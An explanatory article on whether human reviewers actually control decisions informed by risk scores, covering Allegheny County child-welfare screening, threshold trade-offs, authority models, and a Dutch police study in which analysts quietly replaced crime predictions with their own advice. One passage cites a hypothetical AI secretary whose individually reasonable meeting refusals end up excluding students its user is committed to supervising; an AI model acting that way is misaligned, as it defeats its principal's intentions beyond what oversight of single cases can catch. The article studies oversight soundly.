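# Human Review of Algorithmic Outputs When Intermediaries Interpret Them: Does the Reviewer Control the Decision?

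## How a risk score reaches the person who decides

In human review of algorithmic outputs, a computer model assesses a case and a person then decides what to do about it. Child-welfare offices use it to choose which reports of neglect to investigate, benefit agencies to look for fraud, and hospitals to plan surgery. The model usually supplies a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a bad outcome is. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes such tools as distilling the available information about a case into that one number.

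The reviewer is the person with the right to accept, change or reject what the system recommends. In the simplest case, the reviewer looks at the score and the case, then decides. Many organisations add an intermediary, such as an analyst who writes a briefing, a nurse who phones the doctor, or a rule that turns the number into a label. An intermediary is any person, rule or program that selects, translates or adds to the model's output before it reaches the reviewer. The reviewer then judges an account of the output, which makes it harder to say who controls the decision.

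### One report of neglect, step by step

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a model in its child-welfare intake office since August 2016 and has published a good deal about how the model works. Suppose a neighbour calls the county's hotline about two siblings, aged four and nine, whose parents leave them alone in the evenings. The law lets the county either investigate reports of this kind ("screen in") or dismiss them ("screen out").

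The neighbour who makes the report and the caseworker who takes it, known as the call screener, are the first people to shape the score. The screener checks the details with the caller and against official records, adds any other relevant members of the household, and then runs the model (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The model draws on the criminal-justice and welfare records of everyone on the referral. If the screener leaves out the mother's boyfriend, the model doesn't use his record, and nobody who sees the score later can tell from it that he is missing.

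The model's builders took nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 data features for each, and looked for patterns that predicted what later happened to the children. Harm is hard to find in administrative records, so the current model uses a proxy that courts do record. It predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. An early version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again, but the county dropped this because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The public can easily miss the choice of proxy. On its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county calls the score an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, which is broader and vaguer than removal by a judge.

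In the version that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, two models each gave every child on the referral a probability, and the software then converted each probability into a whole number from 1 to 20 according to its rank. A 20 therefore means "among the riskiest twentieth of cases" and is not a probability. The screener saw the highest number that either model gave to any of the children. If the four-year-old scores 19 and the nine-year-old scores 8, the screen shows 19. Whoever chose the maximum over the average decided that one endangered child is enough to raise the alarm. That decision seems sensible, but the score doesn't show that anyone made it.

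County policy determines how the score appears on screen. Under the rules the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in 2024, if a household includes a child under 16 and the score is 18 to 20, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to "screen in" by default. If all the children are seven or older and the score is 1 to 12, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software sets the opposite default. All other scores appear as numbers. Managers have changed these rules over the years, and they can do so without altering the model.

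The siblings' score of 19 reaches the screener as a label. Supervisors may override the default, and the department reports that they do so regularly, in an office that makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. If the report is screened in, an investigator visits the family, but neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The department reasons that the score then cannot affect the finding on maltreatment or a decision to remove a child, although the investigator does know that someone thought the visit worthwhile.

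### Thresholds, false alarms and missed cases

The step from 17 to 18 crosses a threshold, the value at which the organisation starts to treat a case differently. Thresholds discard information. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a Google lesson for programmers, describes a spam filter with a threshold of 0.5, which gives an email with a 51% chance of being spam the same label as one with a 99% chance.

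Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work this through for a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The reasoning fits in a line of algebra. Let *p* be that probability, *B* the benefit of advanced surgery to a patient whose tumour is malignant, and *H* the harm of the same surgery to a patient whose tumour is benign. Advanced surgery is worthwhile on average when

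*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, that is, when *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, and the surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5% a surgeon tolerates up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one, and at 40% no more than three for every two. More data about the model would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes part of the decision before the reviewer sees the case.

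An invented example helps distinguish the errors. An agency receives 1,000 referrals, of which 200 would end in harm if nobody acted. The model flags 250 of the 1,000 referrals.

| | Would end in harm | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 (correct) | 100 (false alarms) | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 (missed cases) | 700 (correct) | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A false alarm, or false positive, is a flagged case that would have come to no harm. A missed case, or false negative, is a harmful case that the model did not flag. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 150 out of 250, or 60%. The model flags 150 of the 200 harmful cases, or 75%, and misses 50.

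An official who picked referrals at random would be right 20% of the time, so the model's 60% is three times as good. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reports a similar advantage for a model that looks for fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. In its official record of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP reports that it was about three times as effective as a random control group in 2024/25. Still, at 60%, four flagged referrals in ten are false alarms. The 60% is also an average, so the flagged group can include both near-certain cases and cases that barely cleared the threshold.

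A stricter threshold might flag only 125 referrals, 100 of them correctly. Precision would then rise to 80%, but missed cases would double from 50 to 100.

### Between the model and the reviewer

In this example, an analyst reads the model's output for each of the 1,000 referrals and writes a short briefing. A manager, who is the reviewer, reads the briefing and decides whether to send an investigator. The analyst can quote the score, round it, explain it, leave it out, or add something a colleague mentioned. The manager sees what the analyst chose to write and then chooses what to pass on to the investigator.

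Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, studied Dutch police intelligence officers who translated a model's crime predictions for police management. By contrast, reviewers at the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) receive no risk rating and do not learn that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in control-group cases to guard against human bias. The DWP's model therefore contributes to the reviewer's reading of a case only by referring it for review.

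Organisations also differ in where they place the person, and the terms for this are inconsistent. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws the clearest distinction. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and *on the loop* if the process runs by itself but they can stop or correct it. Someone whose signature is compulsory is in the loop, however routine signing has become. Baum and Laux point to two neighbouring levels on an older scale of automation. At one, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the other, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the human does not respond, only the second computer acts.

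A third position is *over the loop*. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term for people who set the system's objectives and review its performance in aggregate. Others prefer "human-in-command" for the highest level of authority, but the two terms are not equivalent. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates human-in-command with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a model's predictions about safety risks in a clinical trial. By Baum and Laux's test, that role sounds more like a gate.

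In the running example, the manager is in the loop. A duty officer who could call an investigator back would be on the loop, and the director who sets the threshold and reads the quarterly figures is over the loop. A single system can also require human review for some cases and not others. At the DWP, a person must decide every request that the model refers, but some other requests are approved automatically, so a reviewer may never see a fraudulent request that the model and the department's other checks miss.

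### The usual argument for human review

Organisations that use these models tend to offer the reviewer as the reason not to worry. The DWP calls it the "ultimate safeguard" that a human always intervenes and decides. Allegheny County describes its tool as one that supports professional judgement and does not replace it. Legislators lean on the same thought when they make human oversight a legal duty. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

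1. The reviewer may decide otherwise than the system recommends.
2. What the reviewer reads represents what the system produced.
3. The reviewer can tell when the output is wrong, and departs from it then.
4. This stays true as use goes on.

Therefore the reviewer controls the decision.

Control here means that the reviewer's own judgement of the case affects the result. The first premise establishes only that the reviewer has formal authority, which is the right to decide. A manager who signs whatever arrives has full formal authority, but the model or the analyst determines the outcome.

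An analyst may write "high risk" in a briefing because of a bad feeling about the family. A manager who agrees with the briefing may then think she is agreeing with the model, even though the model didn't produce the judgment she is reviewing.

These numbers show how hard the third premise is to meet. A manager who follows the model on every referral gets 850 of the 1,000 right. To do better, she has to override it selectively. If she dismisses flagged referrals at random, six in ten of the children in those referrals will come to harm. If she investigates unflagged referrals at random, she will find harm in about one in fifteen. The right to override helps only a reviewer who can, at least sometimes, tell the model's 150 errors from its 850 correct outputs.

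A manager in her first week reads each briefing with some suspicion. She may or may not still be suspicious by the two-thousandth briefing, and by then the agency may have retrained the model or replaced the analyst.

Other writers have divided the argument into similar parts. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data-protection watchdog, considers several common assumptions about human oversight too optimistic, including that operators have the authority to decide and that automation doesn't affect their judgement. Organisations using a system, and the people subject to it, may also believe that operators will inevitably catch any anomaly, which the EDPS considers too optimistic as well. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), hold that an overseer is effective only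 with causal power, epistemic access (roughly, relevant knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to the first premise, and epistemic access to the second and third. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) lists "fictional human oversight" among the under-recognised risks of deployed AI systems. That phrase would fit an office where only the first premise holds.

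Any of the four can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test. The next sections cover them in order, starting with how much the right to decide matters when the person who holds it depends on others for information.

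## The right to decide and control over the decision

The first premise, that the reviewer may depart from the system's recommendation, is usually true. The manager in the running example can reject any recommendation that reaches her. How much control this right gives her depends on what she knows when she uses it, and most of that comes from what the analyst wrote.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, elect a company's board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that the company's divisions propose. Under the usual argument for human review, the reviewer would have real authority.

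### Presence, vetoes, influence and responsibility

A person can be present in a decision process without controlling the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, mention an operator whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even if nothing can happen until the button is pushed, the operator has no information on which to decide. Baum and Laux would place this operator in the loop, but they hold that a person who clicks "approve" every time without genuine judgement is not providing oversight.

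A working veto comes closer to control because it makes a different result possible. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* rules out "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or taking an action that the workplace ignores by default. An unattractive option still counts as real. A manager who must do an hour of paperwork for every override therefore has a veto, but to control the decision she also needs to know which cases to override.

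The person who signs a decision may have less influence over it than the person who prepares the papers. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and AI, points out that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives others see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. Causing an outcome is also different from controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobic who sees a good reason to go out and help someone in the street but stays indoors. The behaviour comes from the person's own mind, but good reasons don't change it. Similarly, someone who signs out of habit helps cause the outcome, but good reasons not to sign don't change what they do.

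A person can also be responsible for an outcome without being able to control it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car and still be responsible for the crash, because he chose to drink. So naming a manager as the person responsible for a decision does not give her more control over it.

### Why an uninformed superior says yes

Aghion and Tirole's model shows how somebody can keep the right to decide but lose control without anyone breaking a rule. A superior hires a subordinate to look for a project. There are at least three candidates, which look identical at the start, and some are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing, which yields zero.

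With probability *E*, the superior learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability by working harder. The superior's best project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate may prefer another one, perhaps because it helps his career or takes less work, and if his favourite goes ahead she receives *aB* on average. Here *a* measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest version, it is the probability that the same project is best for both, and she gets nothing from his favourite when their best projects differ.

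In the agency, the manager is the superior, the analyst is the subordinate, and a "project" is a way of handling a referral. Before the cost of her own effort, the superior's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*.

The first term covers the case in which she knows which project is best for her (probability *E*). She chooses it whatever the subordinate proposed, and gets *B*. The second term covers the case in which she doesn't know (probability 1 − *E*) but he does (probability *e*). He proposes his favourite, she approves it, and it is worth *aB* to her. If neither knows, nothing happens and she gets zero, so that case adds no term.

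She approves in the second case because, given what she knows, her other options are worse. If she picks a project herself, she is choosing blindly, and if she refuses, she gets zero. His proposal is worth *aB*, which is more than zero. She would therefore approve it even if she were neither lazy nor deferential.

Suppose *B* = 100, *e* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.6, and compare a superior who usually understands the case with one who rarely does.

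| | *E* = 0.9 | *E* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| She knows, and decides | 90% | 10% |
| Only he knows, and she approves his proposal | 8% | 72% |
| Neither knows, and nothing happens | 2% | 18% |
| Her payoff before effort costs | 90 + 4.8 = 94.8 | 10 + 43.2 = 53.2 |

Her formal authority is complete in both columns. In the second, the subordinate in effect decides nearly three-quarters of the cases.

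A good payoff doesn't show that she is in control, either. If *E* stays at 0.1 and *a* rises to 0.9, so that the subordinate wants nearly what she wants, her payoff rises from 53.2 to 74.8, but he still decides 72% of the cases. Likewise, an agency with an excellent analyst may make good decisions that its manager doesn't control.

Greater agreement also gives her less reason to look, because each extra percentage point of *E* is worth (1 − *ea*)*B*/100 to her, which is 0.52 when *a* is 0.6 and 0.28 when *a* is 0.9. The more often she knows the answer herself, the less often the subordinate's proposal matters, so he puts less effort into finding one. In the full model, *e* would therefore fall as *E* rose from 0.1 to 0.9, but the table holds it at 0.8 to keep the arithmetic simple.

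Her right to decide can also give the subordinate a reason to withhold information from her. Suppose he has background that would make her own enquiries easier. If he shares it, she will learn the answer more often and overrule him more often. When her favourite goes ahead, he gets a fraction of what his own favourite would bring him, and in the model he shares the background only if that fraction is larger than *e*. With *e* at 0.8 and the fraction at 0.6, he withholds it. If she could not overrule him, he would not have this reason to withhold it.

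Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that an uninformed superior's authority is useless only if, as they assume, any serious project her subordinate might propose is at least as good for her as doing nothing. If one of the projects would harm her, and he can prove what he knows, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that one out. A superior who can demand proof therefore keeps some power even when she is uninformed. The analyst could attach the model's original output to his briefing to prove what it recommended, but he couldn't prove that he has a bad feeling about the family.

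The model is theoretical, with business anecdotes as support. According to the paper, real authority is hard to measure, and even a count of how often superiors overrule subordinates would need correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect them to be rejected. The model also treats knowledge as all or nothing, so it fits a manager who knows nothing about a case better than one who has read two careful pages on it.

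### How superiors lose control

Overload is the most familiar cause. A superior with more subordinates has less attention for each, so *E* falls for all of them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run organisation is always overloaded, meaning that the last subordinate costs more in supervision than he brings in if everyone's effort is held fixed. The organisation hires him anyway because a busy superior can't interfere much, and subordinates who expect little interference try harder. She couldn't get the same effort by promising to leave them alone, because they wouldn't believe her.

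That reasoning suits a company that wants ideas from its divisions. It suits a child-welfare office less well, because the office presents its reviewer to the public as a safeguard, and an analyst with more initiative does not replace that safeguard. The reasoning does suggest that a sensible staffing decision may leave a reviewer overloaded, and that she can lose control without anyone having planned it.

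The more a superior would lose by waiting, the more reason she has to approve a proposal without investigating it. Suppose she can investigate only after the proposal arrives, and the project earns nothing until she approves it. She compares the earnings lost in a day's delay with her chance of discovering something better that day. If she ignores interest and has a 10% chance per day of finding the answer, then at *a* = 0.6 she should approve at once whenever the decision matters for 15 days or less. At *a* = 0.9 the limit rises to 90 days. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners who get involved only when a thesis is finished and then usually have to accept it. A subordinate with something to hide might delay his proposal for this reason, although a late proposal could also make the superior suspicious.

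Performance pay gives a subordinate more control in two ways. Sharing in the profits makes him work harder, so he more often has a project to propose. His superior also checks less, partly because he is working harder and partly because his share of the profits reduces hers. The paper cites General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the established businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment.

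Adding superiors may not give them more control over the decision. If several superiors share the benefit of checking, each has less reason to do it, and a subordinate may be able to play them off against each other. But adding superiors can increase checking when the work gets steeply harder the more one person does, because several people can each do a little. Conflicting interests can also make each superior more eager to check for herself.

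A superior may also choose not to overrule a subordinate. If she wants subordinates to show initiative, she can build a reputation for overruling them only when it matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she approves the project knowing that she would have preferred another.

Software can take the subordinate's place in this theory. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the theory to AI decision support, argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the formal sign-off. The payoff formula applies even if the system has no interests of its own, as long as its proposals sometimes differ from what a well-informed manager would have chosen.

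In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) rework the model to study how an AI affects the effort of the person working with it. An organisation gives the final decision either to a human or to an AI that knows the answer with probability *E*, and the human chooses how hard to study the case. Suppose effort has their simplest cost function and the human values the AI's choice 60% as much as their own favourite. If *E* is 0.5, the human learns the answer 70% of the time when holding the final decision and 50% when the AI holds it. If *E* is 0.9, those figures drop to 46% and 10%.

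The right to decide helps because it gives people more reason to gather information. But they still put in less effort as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues call falling asleep at the wheel. The loss from this reduced effort can outweigh the gain from the AI. In the version of the model where the AI has the final say and everyone's interests agree perfectly, the organisation earns 100 with no AI, 75 with an AI that finds the answer half the time, and 100 with a perfect one.

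### Meaningful human control

The economic model describes who determines the choice, but not whether that person understands what they are doing. Philosophers took up that question in the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" over lethal force but few people could say what that required.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action when it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines and the people around them, and set two necessary conditions for control, *tracking* and *tracing*.

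Tracking requires the whole arrangement to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, so that its behaviour would be different if the facts or the reasons were. An image classifier illustrates the factual side. It distinguished wolves from huskies very well in the photographs it was given, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

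If a manager reads only an analyst's summary, her control over the decision depends on what would have changed the summary. If the analyst writes "high risk" for every family with an earlier referral, he may be right most of the time, but her decisions then depend on the earlier referral and not on the condition of the children. The summary also has to reflect her own reasons. Suppose she decides that unpaid rent is no ground for sending an investigator. If the analyst keeps counting unpaid rent without mentioning it, her decisions will stay the same.

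A set of summaries can fail this test even if each one passes it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group, each time for a good reason such as a scheduling conflict or a peripheral topic. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, whom she is committed to supervising. A manager who approves briefings one at a time could miss a similar pattern for years.

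Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, tracing fails because an organisation names as responsible a manager who does not understand the system and cannot change it.

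To meet this condition, a manager who reads an analyst's summary instead of the model's output would need to know, before relying on the summary, what the score predicts (in Allegheny County, removal by a judge) and what the analyst does to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who must check, before relying on the aircraft's systems, whether they will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. Designers in turn owe him a system that he can check. An agency fails to give its manager such a system if it never lets her compare a summary with the model's output.

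The condition is easy to fail because the same person has to satisfy both parts of it. In the military example, nobody does, because the programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The same could happen in the agency without any bad faith. The analyst knows that he softened a score but regards the decision as the manager's. The manager also regards it as hers, but believes that she has read the model's actual output.

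This account is in one respect less demanding than the usual argument for human review. Tracking requires the system to follow the relevant human reasons, which may be those of a designer, a legislator or a policy-maker rather than the reviewer's. If a director sets a sensible threshold, understands the model and answers for the results, the agency might have meaningful human control even though the manager controls nothing. That may be a good way to run an agency, but the agency should not then present the manager's signature as the safeguard.

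Whose reasons count is disputed. Baum and colleagues report the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp's objection that if the system must follow reasons that would hold for anybody, tracking can't establish who controls it. They reply that the relevant reasons depend on a person's role. A supervisor has reasons to make time for her students that a stranger lacks. Similarly, the manager's job would determine which considerations her briefings must respond to.

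### Three reviewers

Suppose three managers at the agency have the same right to reject the system's recommendations. Ruth opens the file in every case and forms her own view, and so far she has always agreed with the system. Paul signs without reading. Nadia reads and considers every briefing carefully, but she sees only what the analyst chose to include in it.

Ruth and Paul have identical records, so counting overrides doesn't distinguish them. They differ in how they would have acted in other cases. If the model had scored the wrong family, Ruth would have found the error in the file and stopped, while Paul would have signed. Baum and Laux make a similar point about people who monitor a system and decide not to step in. These people don't change the output, but they would have prevented a defective one. Ruth would also have real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model, where an informed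 superior has it even when she and her subordinate want the same thing.

Her record should still worry the agency. In the running example, the model gets 150 of 1,000 referrals wrong, and if Ruth agreed with it on all 1,000, she agreed with those 150 errors. Nobody could have foreseen some of them, but if she missed every one, her checking probably catches only gross mistakes, like the wrong family's name on a file. Ruth controls the decision in the cases where she would notice an error, and those may be a small part of her caseload.

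Paul is present, his veto works and nothing happens without his signature. He still has no control over the decision, because he hasn't judged the case himself and so his judgement can't affect the result. If the analyst is good and Paul is overloaded, signing without judging the case may be the best use of his time.

Nadia is the hard case, and whether she controls the decision depends on which fact one changes. If the analyst reports that the father has moved out, she takes it into account and may decide differently. If the analyst leaves out that a grandmother has moved in, Nadia cannot consider it, however careful she is. She controls only how to weigh the facts the analyst chooses to report. Aghion and Tirole's model allows for this, since the subordinate can pass on any subset of what he has learned.

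*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* sets a stricter standard, under which approval is substantive only when the person giving it can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. Nadia can override, and if the agency also let her open the file and question the analyst, her position would be much closer to Ruth's.

Baum and Laux ask whether a person could in principle have reached the same judgement independently, or whether the system has shaped how they see the problem. Their example is a clinician whose sense of what a dangerous patient looks like has come to follow the early-warning software she supervises. Similarly, after ten years of reading only the analyst's briefings, Nadia may have learned from him what a dangerous family looks like, which would make her a poor judge of whether he was right.

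### The reviewer who could always look

Nadia can reply that she knows she depends on the analyst, that she chose to, and that she could open the file whenever she liked. Paul could say the same. On this view, relying on the analyst is one way they exercise control.

The ability to intervene is too weak a test of control. The best support for that test comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who describes a driver coasting downhill, satisfied with her speed and direction, without touching the brake or the wheel. She still seems to be in control because she would step in if something went wrong. *Agentially Controlled Action* calls theories that treat this ability as enough for control "mere capacity views" and argues against them with the example of breathing. Most of the time, the brain's respiratory centre controls a person's breathing. People can take over at any moment, but until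 they do, they are not controlling it.

The breathing argument is disputed, but the reply to Nadia doesn't depend on it, because she also falls short of Frankfurt's standard. Carter, discussing the same driver, quotes Frankfurt's requirement that he be ready to intervene and in a position to do so "more or less effectively". A coasting driver is watching the road and will see a child who runs out. When the analyst leaves out the grandmother, Nadia sees an ordinary briefing that gives her no reason to open the file, and Paul doesn't even see the briefing.

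The economic model leads to the same answer. The superior with *E* = 0.1 could have looked into any case, but looking takes effort, so she reasonably chose to do little of it, and the subordinate decided 72% of the cases. That figure already accounts for her ability to look.

A manager can still keep a kind of control over a delegated decision if she acts both before and after it is made. Baum and colleagues draw on an old management rule they trace to Peter Drucker: set goals and limits beforehand, let the subordinate do the work, and assess the results afterwards. For AI agents, they want the manager to write down what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when it must hand a case back. She then inspects what happened and revises the terms. Human subordinates need less of this in writing because they share training and a workplace with their manager, and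 she can ask them whether they see why something matters. With an AI agent, there is no guarantee that such a conversation will change how it behaves.

A manager could tell the analyst always to report who lives in the house, and check twenty files a month to see whether he does. This would give her real influence over how the agency decides cases in general, but not control over each decision. Baum and Laux make the same distinction, arguing that terms set in advance and reviews held afterwards affect the process but cannot correct the particular decision that went wrong. The twenty files also would not help her much unless they included the model's original output alongside the analyst's briefing, so that she could see what he had changed.

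## What analysts did to crime predictions in the Dutch police

The second premise is that what the reviewer reads represents what the system produced. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the Dutch police, where Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva followed the intelligence officers who turned a model's crime predictions into advice for police managers. Waardenburg's doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), reports the study at length. At first the officers copied out everything the model predicted, but by the end they were giving the managers their own analysis instead, and the managers hadn't noticed.

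In terms of the running example, the model's map of likely crime is the output, and the intelligence officers do the analyst's job. The managers, who decide where to send patrols and specialised teams, are the reviewers.

### The station and the model

From October 2016 to April 2019, Waardenburg followed a police intelligence department of about 15 people at a station in a large city. She observed for 565 hours and conducted 33 formal interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, managers and patrol officers. She also did some of the work herself and eventually showed new colleagues how to use the system. Few people would tell a stranger that they had stopped passing on predictions they were supposed to pass on, so a survey would probably have missed what she found.

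The details come from only one station. At regional and national gatherings that Waardenburg attended, officers from other stations agreed that the predictions needed replacing, but she gives no figure for how often their advice departed from the map.

The police built the model, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), in-house, partly to avoid sharing sensitive data with an outside supplier. According to *Predictive policing*, an article on two Dutch systems, the Netherlands was the first country to deploy such a tool nationally. CAS divides the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, the data scientists used three years of records at two-week intervals, with 47 predictive variables. Of these, 28 concerned crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 concerned the population, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households. The police left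 out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

CAS uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. The model multiplies each variable by a weight and adds the results to a constant to get a total, *z*. It then converts *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training the model means finding the weights that best fit the record of which squares had a crime in the following two weeks. In a made-up example with one variable, *z* might be −5 plus 1.5 for every burglary in the past fortnight. A square with no recent burglaries gets a probability of 0.7%, and a square with two gets 12%. Thresholds determine whether a square appears on the map and in what colour, with darker colours for higher probabilities. The software produced new maps every week for four types of crime, divided into four-hour blocks.

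### From copying the predictions to replacing them

Before CAS, the intelligence officers looked things up in police databases for their colleagues, a low-status, back-office job that required no knowledge of statistics. After a test in five cities, evaluators from the Dutch police academy proposed that these officers should also update the predictions, add information to them and explain their causes. Explaining causes was difficult because the model finds patterns and doesn't identify causes. The data scientists still assumed that the officers could do it without understanding the model, and one said of them that "they just get the maps".

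The managers never really looked at the maps. They asked the officers for a weekly overview, and in the first stage, which Waardenburg calls the *messenger* role, the officers passed on every prediction. To make the overview, an officer selected every combination of six daily time blocks, seven days and four crime types, 168 in all, and typed whatever appeared into a Word document. On average, each crime type had one predicted time block and one or two predicted areas a day, so a week's list had about 28 timeframes and up to 56 locations. One officer recalled that it took a day or two to do properly.

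The officers copied everything because they were afraid of leaving out a prediction that later came true. They also wrongly assumed that the managers knew what the predictions were based on. Even these lists lost some of the output. The sample entry in the thesis names a crime, a day, a time and a neighbourhood, which is less precise than a 125-metre square, and it omits the shade of the colour. Still, the second premise came closest to being true at this stage, when the managers also had little use for the output. Rudy, a manager (all the names are pseudonyms), explained that they were quick to ignore predictions that were too broad.

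The officers then tried to learn more about the model and police work, and became *interpreters*. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why a square had turned red. Wendy, an intelligence officer, would have settled for the three most important variables. Her colleague Fred wanted the reasons because they affected what the police should do. He could suggest patrols if the model flagged an area because of past burglaries, or warning residents to improve their locks if it flagged the area because they had money.

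The data scientists sent a list of the variables without saying which of them mattered for a given prediction. They said the calculations were probably too complex for human reasoning. That is surprising for logistic regression, because anyone who has the weights can work out how much each variable adds to a square's total. In the invented version above, two burglaries add 3. Ranking the 47 variables by how much they add would need careful reading because they overlap, and it wouldn't reveal causes, but it could have given Fred a rough idea of whether burglaries or house prices contributed more to a red square's total.

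Waardenburg describes the boundary between the officers and the model as impassable, though she also calls CAS a relatively simple learning algorithm. Some of the difficulty was surely organisational, because the data scientists worked in a different building, met the officers about twice a year and saw no need to be closer to daily police work.

The data scientists didn't take much advice from the officers either. The officers had noticed that when a burglary happened while the residents were out, the report gave a period, such as 08:00 to 18:00. They concluded that CAS used only the start of that period, which would explain why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. When the officers suggested another method, the data scientists replied that their own was the only scientifically proven one.

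The analysts had more success with the police. They printed out predictions, sat down with patrol officers and asked what they thought of them. They learned that managers wanted short documents with concrete details, preferably including suspects. So they gave managers only 5 of about 28 predicted timeframes and 2 of about 56 predicted locations.

They also deleted predictions that made no sense to them. For example, they removed a burglary prediction if no burglaries had happened the week before. This rule overrode the model where it could add the most, because managers can usually work out without a model that burglars may return to an area they visited last week.

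Some of the choices had nothing to do with risk. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, describes how an intelligence officer called Louisa had to choose which burglary hotspots to recommend in November 2017. CAS had flagged two familiar places and two that it otherwise never flagged. She and a colleague chose the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored if the hotspots stayed the same. A reader of the recommendation would naturally have taken it as a judgement about where burglary was most likely.

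Just as important, the intelligence officers added information that CAS had not linked to its predictions. They wrote that an area had outdated locks or mainly student houses, or that a rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts was nearby, and they named suspects who had been active there before. Rienks and Schuilenburg (2020) distinguish "predictive mapping", which forecasts where and when crime will happen, from "predictive identification", which forecasts who will commit it or fall victim to it, and they class CAS as mapping. The police had deliberately kept individuals out of the model, but the officers added suspects by hand, so patrols received a suspect's name alongside a statistical prediction about a place.

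In the last stage the officers became *curators*. Rick, the head of their department, suggested that the gap between the model and human interpretation might be too wide to close and that they should use their own expertise. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool that stored and coded police reports. It contained no learning algorithm and showed only past patterns, but the officers could see how it reached its results. It estimated burglary times with a weighted average of the periods given in the reports, which addressed their complaint about start times.

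From then on, they usually identified a problem themselves and looked at CAS afterwards, if at all. Wendy described checking that CAS supported a judgement they had already made. Such a check can make an officer more confident but is unlikely to change her mind. The managers received one slide with a short recommendation and no source. One recommendation was to test drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights at named locations.

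### How the managers came to miss it

The data scientists and the managers both contributed to this outcome, though nobody had planned it. The data scientists asked the officers to add causes to the predictions, but gave them no way to find out what a prediction was based on and dismissed their corrections. When the officers stopped asking, the data scientists assumed things were going well. Their head believed that the officers were making the predictions meaningful to the police.

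The managers asked for as little detail as possible and rewarded the officers for keeping to that. They gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings, looked at their phones during the explanations, and still followed the advice. An officer who had presented the full list to no effect could see that managers acted on a bare recommendation. Wendy said that the department now had "a seat at the table".

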